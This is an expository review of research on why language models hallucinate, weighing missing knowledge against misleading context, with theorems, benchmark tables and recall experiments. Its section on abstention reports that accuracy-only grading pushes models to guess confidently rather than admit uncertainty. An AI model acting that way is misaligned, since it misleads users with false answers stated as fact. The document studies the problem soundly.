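# Do language models hallucinate from missing knowledge or from context, and what does the answer mean for self-correction?

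## The two explanations and what each predicts

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Some of what it writes is fluent but false, and researchers call these statements hallucinations. There are two competing explanations for them. The missing-knowledge account is that the model never learned the correct fact in training. The context account is that the preceding text, including the words the model has just written, leads it into an error that it could avoid or recognise in a different context. Which explanation is correct affects whether a model can fix its own mistakes or needs outside information.

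### How a language model writes

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token; sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers on different days. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. For an answer made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, this gives:

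P(answer | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × P(x₃ | prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, and ordinary generation never deletes any of that text. Even after a model writes "sorry, that was wrong", the wrong word continues to influence what follows.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, adjusts them to minimise −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over an enormous body of text, which means making the token that really came next as probable as possible. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) points out that this sum measures agreement with the training text, not truth, so a common falsehood can outrank a rare fact. This holds strictly only for pre-training, because later training on instructions and human preferences uses other objectives.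 During pre-training the model predicts from text that already exists, while in use it predicts from its own output, including its mistakes. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the causes of hallucination, since one wrong token can cause errors through the rest of a passage.

This makes the context account plausible but doesn't establish it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn against blaming errors on a badly chosen opening. They note that any probability distribution over whole texts implies a set of next-word predictions, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. They argue that errors follow from fitting a model to the distribution of language, which means a model would make some errors even if it did not write from left to right.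 This doesn't settle how many errors the left-to-right procedure adds, and they acknowledge that a particular architecture can add some.

### Hallucination, parametric knowledge and context

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. The word first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to claims that the source document did not support, even true ones, and many later writers use it for anything fluent and factually wrong. Liu and colleagues propose that whether a statement is a hallucination depends on the reference chosen for what is true and the rule for settling conflicts between sources. Suppose a prompt contains a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real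 address. The reply is wrong if judged against the passage but right if judged against the real world.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. This is close to the definition in Alansari and Luqman's survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025). Some researchers use a narrower definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues, in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), count only confident errors and put hedged ones, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe…", in a separate class, because a hedge at least warns the reader. The cases that follow are mainly false statements about the world.

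Parametric knowledge is what a model stored in its weights during training. Context is all the text the model conditions on when it picks the next token. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) makes the same distinction between what a model learns in pre-training and what it sees at the time of use. In a closed-book test, where the model has no search tool or documents, the facts in a correct answer have to come from the weights.

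Context comes from three places:

- The user's text and instructions, which may carry a false premise or a misleading example.
- Retrieved passages, which a search system finds and places in the prompt.
- The model's own earlier output, including any thinking, the intermediate text that some models generate before the final answer.

The model receives the question, any search results and its own earlier output as one sequence of tokens. A user can reword the question and an engineer can filter the search results, but neither has much control over a wrong word the model wrote earlier in its answer.

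### One answer with two kinds of error

In an invented example, someone asks a model about the education of Edda Korvald, a chemist who took her doctorate at Uppsala in 1931. The model begins: "Korvald took her doctorate at the University of". Its weights hold almost no information about Korvald but a lot about Scandinavian surnames and chemistry departments, so the probability spreads over Oslo, Copenhagen, Uppsala and a few others. The decoding rule picks Oslo, and the model continues: "under Halvard Lunde, with a thesis on the chlorides of tungsten." Halvard Lunde never existed, but once Oslo is in the context, Norwegian professors become likelier supervisors, and a thesis title often comes next in a biography.

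The model got Oslo wrong because it lacked the knowledge. Context partly explains Lunde and the tungsten thesis, since the model would probably have named a different professor after a different university. So both explanations can be right about different words in the same answer.

But an error can "owe something to context" in two ways. In the first, the weights hold the name of Korvald's real supervisor, or enough about Korvald to reject Lunde, and a separate question would show it. The word "Oslo" then kept the model from using that knowledge. In the second, the weights hold nothing about her supervisor, so the model was likely to write some falsehood anyway, and "Oslo" determined which one. Only the first case supports the context account as defined above, and only in that case can the model correct the error from its own knowledge.

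Real model answers look much like the invented one. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each model gave a different title, year and university, and none got the title or the year right.

### What it means for a model to know something

The definitions above depend on what a model "could otherwise" say, which varies with how one tests it. One can test whether a model produces a fact when asked, recognises it when shown it, or completes it in the setting where it first appeared, and a model may pass one of these tests but fail another.

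Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test of these differences from 2,150 Wikipedia facts. To see whether a model has stored a fact, they give it the original article up to the point where the answer would appear, then have it continue the text or answer a question placed there. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses on either task are right. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to say which band played its first gig there. To test recognition, they use multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. The strongest models had stored nearly every fact in the test, but when they answered without thinking,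 they failed the ordinary questions for at least a quarter of the facts.

Other researchers use different tests for whether a model knows something. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, treat knowledge as a spectrum and study only its two ends. They take six answers to each question and count the knowledge as missing if none is right and present if all are. Kim and colleagues use a looser test, counting knowledge as accessible if any rewording, instruction or decoding setting produces the right answer without adding hints.

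If a model gets a fact right about one time in ten, researchers can reach different verdicts about the same model, depending on their method. Kim and colleagues would try 30 rewordings of the question, very likely find a correct answer, and call the knowledge accessible. Simhi and colleagues would label the knowledge missing if all six tries failed, and otherwise drop the question. Calderon and colleagues would say the model does not know the fact, though it may have stored it.

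Each test also has a weakness. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the recognition test needs repeated trials. The any-rewording rule risks counting luck as knowledge. Among errors that some rewording fixed, the typical question was answered correctly in only 17% of rewordings for one of the two models tested and 13% for the other. The rule can also miss knowledge. Kim and colleagues note that trying more rewordings can move a fact from inaccessible to accessible but never back, so their count of inaccessible facts is an upper limit. Results also depend on the instructions. When the models could only answer, 36% of their errors were confident and survived every rewording. That share fell to 4% when one of the instructions invited them to say "I don't know", and most of the difference became admissions of uncertainty.

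A third possibility, recall failure, fits neither account neatly. The weights hold the fact and nothing in the prompt is misleading, but the model still does not produce the fact in reply to a plain question. Kim and colleagues would class many such cases as errors of context, since a different wording may fix them. It is better to keep the two separate, because a question that fails to elicit a fact is different from text that pushes the model toward a falsehood.

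### What each account predicts

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes. If they only described errors after the event, they would be hard to tell apart.

| Intervention | If the fact is missing | If the context caused the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again in a new session | Still wrong, often with a different wrong answer each time | The model gives the right answer, or rejects its earlier claim |
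| Replace the first error and let the model continue | Later claims may change, but a true replacement helps no more than a false one | Later errors fall, and a true replacement helps more than a false one |
| Supply a document containing the fact | The answer becomes right, if the model uses the document | The answer may become right, but the document was not strictly necessary |
| Let the model think longer | Little gain | Gain if the thinking avoids the misleading text, loss if it adds false claims |

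Asking again in a new session is the easiest of these tests. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for a birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates, which is consistent with guessing. In support of the context explanation, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that models often reject, in a new session, false claims they had made to justify a wrong answer. The test works only if the new question leaves out whatever misled the model before, such as a user's false premise.

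Replacing the first error with the truth is more informative, provided one also tries replacing it with a different falsehood. Without that control, any drop in later errors looks as if the model has recovered knowledge that the first error suppressed. Sadi and colleagues tried both replacements on questions about obscure facts, and the falsehood reduced later errors about as much as the truth did.

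Giving a model a relevant document does little to distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that its answers will improve. *KScope* (2025) compares nine models with and without supporting text. It reports many more consistently correct answers with the text, but also cases in which the text seemed to confuse the model into guessing. If a model still fails when the text contains the answer, it has some problem besides a missing fact.

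The effect of longer thinking is the hardest result to interpret. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, compared with 5–20% of those not stored. A gain from thinking therefore points toward a recall failure at least as much as toward a misleading context. But thinking also becomes part of the context, and Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that when a model states false facts while thinking, its final answer is more likely to be false too.

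### Why the dispute matters for correction

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) divides correction into an initial answer, feedback on it, and a refined answer. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer without outside information or feedback. In external correction, the revision draws on an outside source, such as search results, a document, a calculator or a person. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) stresses that gains from external feedback do not show that a model can find its own mistakes. An answer key is also external feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that some early successes at "self-correction" relied on an answer key to determine when the model should stop revising, and that the gains vanished without it.

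The same paper raises the question of why a model that can correct itself didn't give the right answer in the first place. The missing-knowledge account has no good answer, because a second look draws on the same weights. If they do not contain Korvald's university, the model can only replace Oslo with another guess. On the context account, the first answer may have been influenced by text that a review could leave out. However, an ordinary request to "check your answer" leaves the faulty answer in the context while the model reviews it. Checking the claim in a new session removes that answer, and still counts as intrinsic self-correction because no new information comes in.

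The right remedy therefore depends on the cause. Simhi and colleagues recommend that a model consult an outside source or decline to answer when it lacks the fact, while a model that has the fact may only need a different prompt. In their experiments, adding an instruction to be factual and precise fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge, but never more than about 3% of the errors they made without it. Kim and colleagues advise trying other phrasings before adding external knowledge. Of the 91 papers they audited, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of those had not tested whether rewording the question would remove the error.

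Going straight to search costs money and takes time, and it can also introduce errors. Retrieved passages become part of the model's context, so a search that returns the wrong page can cause a wrong answer to a question the model would have answered correctly without searching.

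## Errors about facts the model never learned

Some evidence for the missing-knowledge account comes from comparing a model's accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant training documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

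People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models, which suggests that questions about obscure things aren't simply harder. To test for cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions (about 30% of the training text), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that only ever had a few, so the experiment is better evidence about common facts than about rare ones. The document counts are also rough, since only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

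*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports the same pattern using a measure of fame that is easier to compute, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. Its test set, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about facts such as a film's director or a person's occupation. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Models did well on questions about a subject's country however obscure the subject was, probably because they could often guess the country from the name without knowing anything about the subject.

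### Whether larger models close the gap

Larger models know more rare facts, but the gain is slow. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that trend, they estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That figure depends heavily on how developers trained models at the time, with few passes over the same text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 10¹² parameters could hold every fact in the public database Wikidata, if the model trained on each fact 100 times.

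Li's own test has 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy again rose with the logarithm of size. Newer models did not score measurably better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have been catching up quickly with older, larger ones on reasoning tests. Li's explanation is that a model can't work out a museum's founding year from other things it knows, so it has to store the year. Even if the plausible range is only 500 years, the exact year takes about nine bits of storage, and models store roughly two to four bits per parameter.

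Models learn more facts as they grow and their training data improves. Li asked each new model about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly stated that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. By April 2026, several leading models could list real challenges from several years. Models are still less accurate on rare subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), longer texts by GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual accuracy on popular subjects, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones.

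A wrong answer about a rare fact doesn't prove that the model never learned it, and many rare facts do turn out to be in the weights. One way to investigate is to check the probability the model assigned to the correct token. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) does this for PopQA errors to which two small models gave a probability of at least 95%. In Mistral-7B the correct token typically ranked 42nd, and in 35% of cases it was not among the top 100. In Qwen-8B it typically ranked 16th and fell outside the top 100 in 19% of cases. On questions about better-known subjects the typical rank was 5 or 6. A very low rank fits the missing-knowledge account well. A middling rank is ambiguous, because a model that has learned only that the answer is a city will still rank the right city above most other tokens.

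### Why a model without the fact writes a false one

Rarity explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it then states a false one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) offers a statistical explanation. Its example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Real text contains many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well has to give them a fair amount of probability. But no rule determines who ate what, so nearly every such sentence the model makes up will be false.

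The argument applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model's rate of false statements is at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small.

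Kalai and colleagues generalised the result in 2025 to cover prompts and the reply "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the same theorems and adds experiments on newer models. The proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid.

Suppose the question is the birthday of Edda Korvald, the invented chemist. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid replies from the training distribution and half are wrong dates picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier in this test: mark a reply as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, and as an error otherwise. Write err for the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv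 for the rate at which the classifier is wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here |V_c| is the number of valid replies to question c, |E_c| is the number of wrong ones, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all questions. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to replies above the threshold and the total probability of those replies in the training distribution.

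The factor of 2 comes from wrong dates that the classifier accepts. In the test, the 364 wrong dates share half the weight, so each counts for 1/728. The model writes each accepted wrong date with a probability above 1/364, which is more than twice that weight. The classifier also errs when it rejects a true date because the model gave it a probability of 1/364 or less. A calibrated model writes replies in this low range about as often as they occur in real text. True dates can account for very little of that probability, since each gets at most 1/364, and the rest goes to wrong dates.

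Pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model gave the replies above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the training loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

### The bound for arbitrary facts, with numbers

The theorem that matters most for missing knowledge concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. For each question, the model of the problem picks one right answer at random from a set of possible answers, independently of all other questions. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%:

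err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

If 20 million of 100 million training statements about birthdays concern people who appear only once, then sr is 0.20. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model, with δ = 0, would therefore give a wrong date for at least 18% of birthday questions from the same distribution. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum drops to about 8%. With 10,000 statements, the third term is so large that the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

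The theorem uses the singletons, people whose birthdays are mentioned once, to estimate how many people are missing from the data altogether. This relies on an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that the share of a sample that occurs exactly once is close to the probability that the next item will be new. The theorem doesn't imply that a model gets the singletons' birthdays wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes an algorithm that nearly reaches the lower bound by memorising every birthday in the training data, including those that occur once, and guessing at random for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated, it errs only on people whose birthdays it never saw, and with the numbers above its error rate is at most about 20%.

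No training method can help with a person whose birthday is absent from the data. Training would have gone exactly the same way whatever the true date was, so we can treat the date as if it were picked at random after training finished. Whichever dates the model favours, its classifier will be wrong about that person half the time on average.

### What the bound assumes and what it leaves out

The theorem describes an idealised situation:

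- The training data contain no false statements.
- Each answer is independent of the others, so a name or a related fact gives no clue.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- Test questions come from the same distribution as training questions.

If we relaxed the first, third or fourth of these assumptions, we should, if anything, expect more errors. Relaxing independence could reduce errors, because real facts often give clues, as Korvald's surname did, and a model can use them to guess better than chance.

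The bound is also informative only when δ is small. A model that gives every birthday it has memorised and writes "I don't know" for everyone else makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because if the training text always gives a date for those other people and the model never does, δ is about 0.20 and the lower bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pre-training alone.

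Poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied the 2023 version of the argument, which has no prompts. They proved that a model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Under their assumptions, adding training data does not eliminate the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The model has to stop making up such statements, and miscalibration helps only if it leads the model to make up fewer of them.

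Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple models on film records. Each model chose the next item in a record from the previous item alone. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. This cut hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, though the drop in hallucinations was statistically significant in only six of eight configurations. Models this simple also produce false records by splicing true ones together, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

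The bound does not explain invented references, a well-known kind of hallucination. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times online, on authors' pages and in indexes, so few of them should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the same parameters have to store many other kinds of information. In that case, the model would still lack the knowledge, even though the facts were in its training text. Models also make errors by repeating falsehoods from their training text, and some have miscounted the letters in a word because they process tokens, not letters.

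### Why models guess when they could abstain

Developers give base models further training, called post-training, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models undermines this by encouraging guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit.

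Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of hallucination. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions it didn't get right.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty for a wrong answer into the question itself. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points.

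Their account predicts how models will tend to behave when developers optimise for accuracy, but training does not always push honesty in one direction. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for correct solutions. The trained model admitted failure in 26% to 90% of its failed attempts, depending on the run. This rate ended higher than the starting model's in half the runs and lower in the other half. The experiment is an imperfect test of the incentive argument, because admitting failure after a wrong solution doesn't reduce the model's reward, whereas abstaining on a factual question gives up the chance of a lucky guess.

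### Familiar and unfamiliar names

To abstain at the right moments, a model must distinguish facts it can recall from facts it cannot. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies part of such a mechanism using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some of these features respond to whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Adjusting them could make the model refuse questions about familiar subjects, or invent details about unfamiliar ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features came from a base model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training used a distinction the model had already learned. They also interfere with the parts of the network that carry information about a subject to the position where the answer begins.

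A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about its bearer, so a mechanism that responds to names could let the model answer too readily when the name is famous but the fact is obscure. Results for GPT-5.4 in *Beyond Questions* (2026) are consistent with this. The model produced 34% of the reference facts in the least popular third of the paper's popularity scale and 47% in the most popular third, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose, so the pattern is not general, and the test did not examine either model's internal features.

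### Error rates without search

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA, with default settings and no instructions about when to abstain. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

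| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | No answer with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro had by far the most right answers, but it almost never abstained, so it gave false answers to nearly all the questions it didn't get right. Claude Opus 4.5 got far fewer right but declined to answer about half of the rest, so the two models had similar error rates despite very different levels of knowledge. These figures are from early 2026, and all four models have since had successors. They also don't measure error rates in everyday use, since the questions can be very obscure, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

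### What a second look can and cannot do

The theorem for arbitrary facts holds however a model arrives at its final answer, so it also covers a model that revises its answers. If Korvald's birthday was never in the training data, the model's second or tenth guess is as likely to be wrong as its first.

A model that rechecks a false answer can still replace it with an abstention. GPT-5-mini's behaviour suggests that a model can be quite good at choosing when to abstain. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess every time, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and wrong answers by about 56. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right, so it had mostly been declining questions it could not answer.

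The two-answer safeguard also works without outside information. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from 28% to 9%, but also lowered its right answers by 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5's errors fell less, from 30% to 20%. Most of the remaining errors are probably cases where the model gave the same wrong answer twice. The confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* are of this kind, since a model that gives a wrong token 95% probability will nearly always choose it again.

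When two of a model's answers agree, the model is consistent but may still be wrong. Karpowicz (2025) argues more generally, in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, that in the worst case no signal inside a model can certify that a statement is true. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's result, the paper's impossibility theorem sets no minimum rate of false statements, because it concerns unjustified confidence, which can accompany a correct answer.

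Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer makes it abstain more often, but not often enough. When the instructions set the penalty at three or nine points, all four models in the table scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had replied "I don't know" to every question.

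## Facts the model has stored but fails to recall

A model can also get a fact wrong even when the fact is stored in its weights. Most tests of factual accuracy can't detect this, because they record only whether an answer is right. WikiProfile, a Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, can distinguish these errors from those that occur because the model hasn't stored the fact.

Each fact comes with ten questions. One fact, for example, is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Both storage questions give the opening of the article. One breaks off at "along with bassist", and the other then asks for the bassist's name. Two of the four recall questions ask for the bassist and two ask for the band. In each pair, one question uses wording close to Wikipedia's and the other uses everyday wording. The last four questions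 repeat the recall questions as multiple choice.

Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models every question eight times, with and without thinking, and used another model to grade the responses. A question's grade, g(q), is the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. As before, a fact is stored if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one storage question, and known if g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions.

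The storage questions always run without thinking, so that the model can't reason its way to the missing words. Combining the two definitions gives five profiles:

- **Direct recall:** stored, and known without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** stored, but known only with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** stored, but not known even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** neither stored nor known.
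- **Inference without encoding:** not stored, but known with thinking.

The profile names make recall failure look rarer than it is, because a model that can produce a fact only after thinking also fails to recall it in reply to a plain question. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
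|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having stored them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%.

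Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose. But larger models store more facts, so they have more to fail to recall. The share of stored facts that the models recalled directly rose from about 6% in the smallest Gemma model to 47% in the largest, so recall improved with size too.

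### Rare facts and reversed questions

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. The gap was much larger in recall than in storage for ten of the 13 models, all but the three smallest Gemma models.

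This changes how to interpret low accuracy on rare facts, at least for strong models. The earlier studies of training frequency used older models that had stored far less, and many of their errors may well have come from missing knowledge. When a recent model gets an obscure Wikipedia fact wrong, it has more often stored the fact but failed to recall it.

Models also recall facts less well when a question reverses the order in which the source text gives them. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its stored facts but both reversed questions for only 74%. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and some attribute it to models learning a link in only one direction. When the questions were multiple-choice, however, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence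 that the models have learned the link in both directions.

A simpler explanation is that when "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can start from the band, as the article does, and check whether Paterson fits. The multiple-choice results therefore show that the weights hold enough information to answer, but not that they hold a separate link from Paterson to the band.

Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates on questions phrased like Wikipedia and the same questions phrased naturally, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. A new wording could still help with some facts and hurt with others, so this result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that rewording a question can fix an error. In WikiProfile, recall depended more on the direction of the question and on how much of the original passage was included with it.

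### Does completing the passage prove storage?

The storage figures are reliable only if the opening of the article doesn't give the answer away. Calderon and colleagues used a model to screen out gaps that common sense could fill. They told it to reject "Iran", for example, as the missing word in a passage on the Strait of Hormuz, because the strait's Persian name appears earlier in the passage.

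But the same instructions accept a passage saying that the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens was refurbished and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the "first modern Olympics". A model that knows where the first modern Games took place could fill this gap without having stored anything about the stadium. This example is not in the final test, but similar facts may be. Stronger models also guess better, so guessing would inflate the storage figures most for the models with the highest scores.

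Two results suggest that the passages don't simply reveal the answers. The smallest Gemma model could complete only 14% of them. The strongest models still counted as storing nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99. A model guessing at random among several candidates would rarely reach that mark. Neither result rules out the possibility that a model makes the same educated guess every time. Testing models on events from after their training would be a more direct check, because every right answer would have to be a guess or an inference.

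The definitions also widen the gap between storage and knowledge, because passing one question out of two is easier than passing all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would store 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though both kinds of question were equally hard. Real results aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but it works in the same direction.

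A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, since they require the same answer as the passage does. Without the passage, GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for about 17% of its stored facts, which is half the headline figure but still a large share.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the result also may not extend beyond Wikipedia. Wikipedia probably features prominently in training data, and even its least-viewed pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an article. A model that has stored 95% of these facts may still have stored nothing about a person like the invented chemist Edda Korvald.

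### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

Thinking is obviously useful for problems with several steps, but it also helps with the facts in WikiProfile, which take only one. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations: thinking might produce more varied answers, so that one is right by luck; it might let the model infer the answer from other facts; or it might help the model find the stored fact.

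In the models trained to think, thinking made right answers more consistent. This counts against the first explanation, because more variety should make a model less consistent. The Gemma models had no such training, and Calderon and colleagues only prompted them to reason step by step. With this prompting, the Gemma models became more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right consistently.

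To separate inference from recall, Calderon and colleagues relied on the finding that thinking recovers a far larger share of stored facts than of unstored ones. The strongest models had stored nearly all the facts, so their recovery rates for unstored facts are based on very few cases. By the published percentages, Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unstored facts. GPT-5-mini had about 360, which makes its comparison more reliable. Thinking recovered about 52% of the facts GPT-5-mini had stored but could not directly recall, and 19% of those it had not stored. Inference could still explain part of the difference, since a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it.

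In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested how the recovery works. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of templated questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the filler mattered, not just the switch to thinking mode. Each extra token gives the network more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

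One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it correctly answered 2018, although it had only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the repeated filler.

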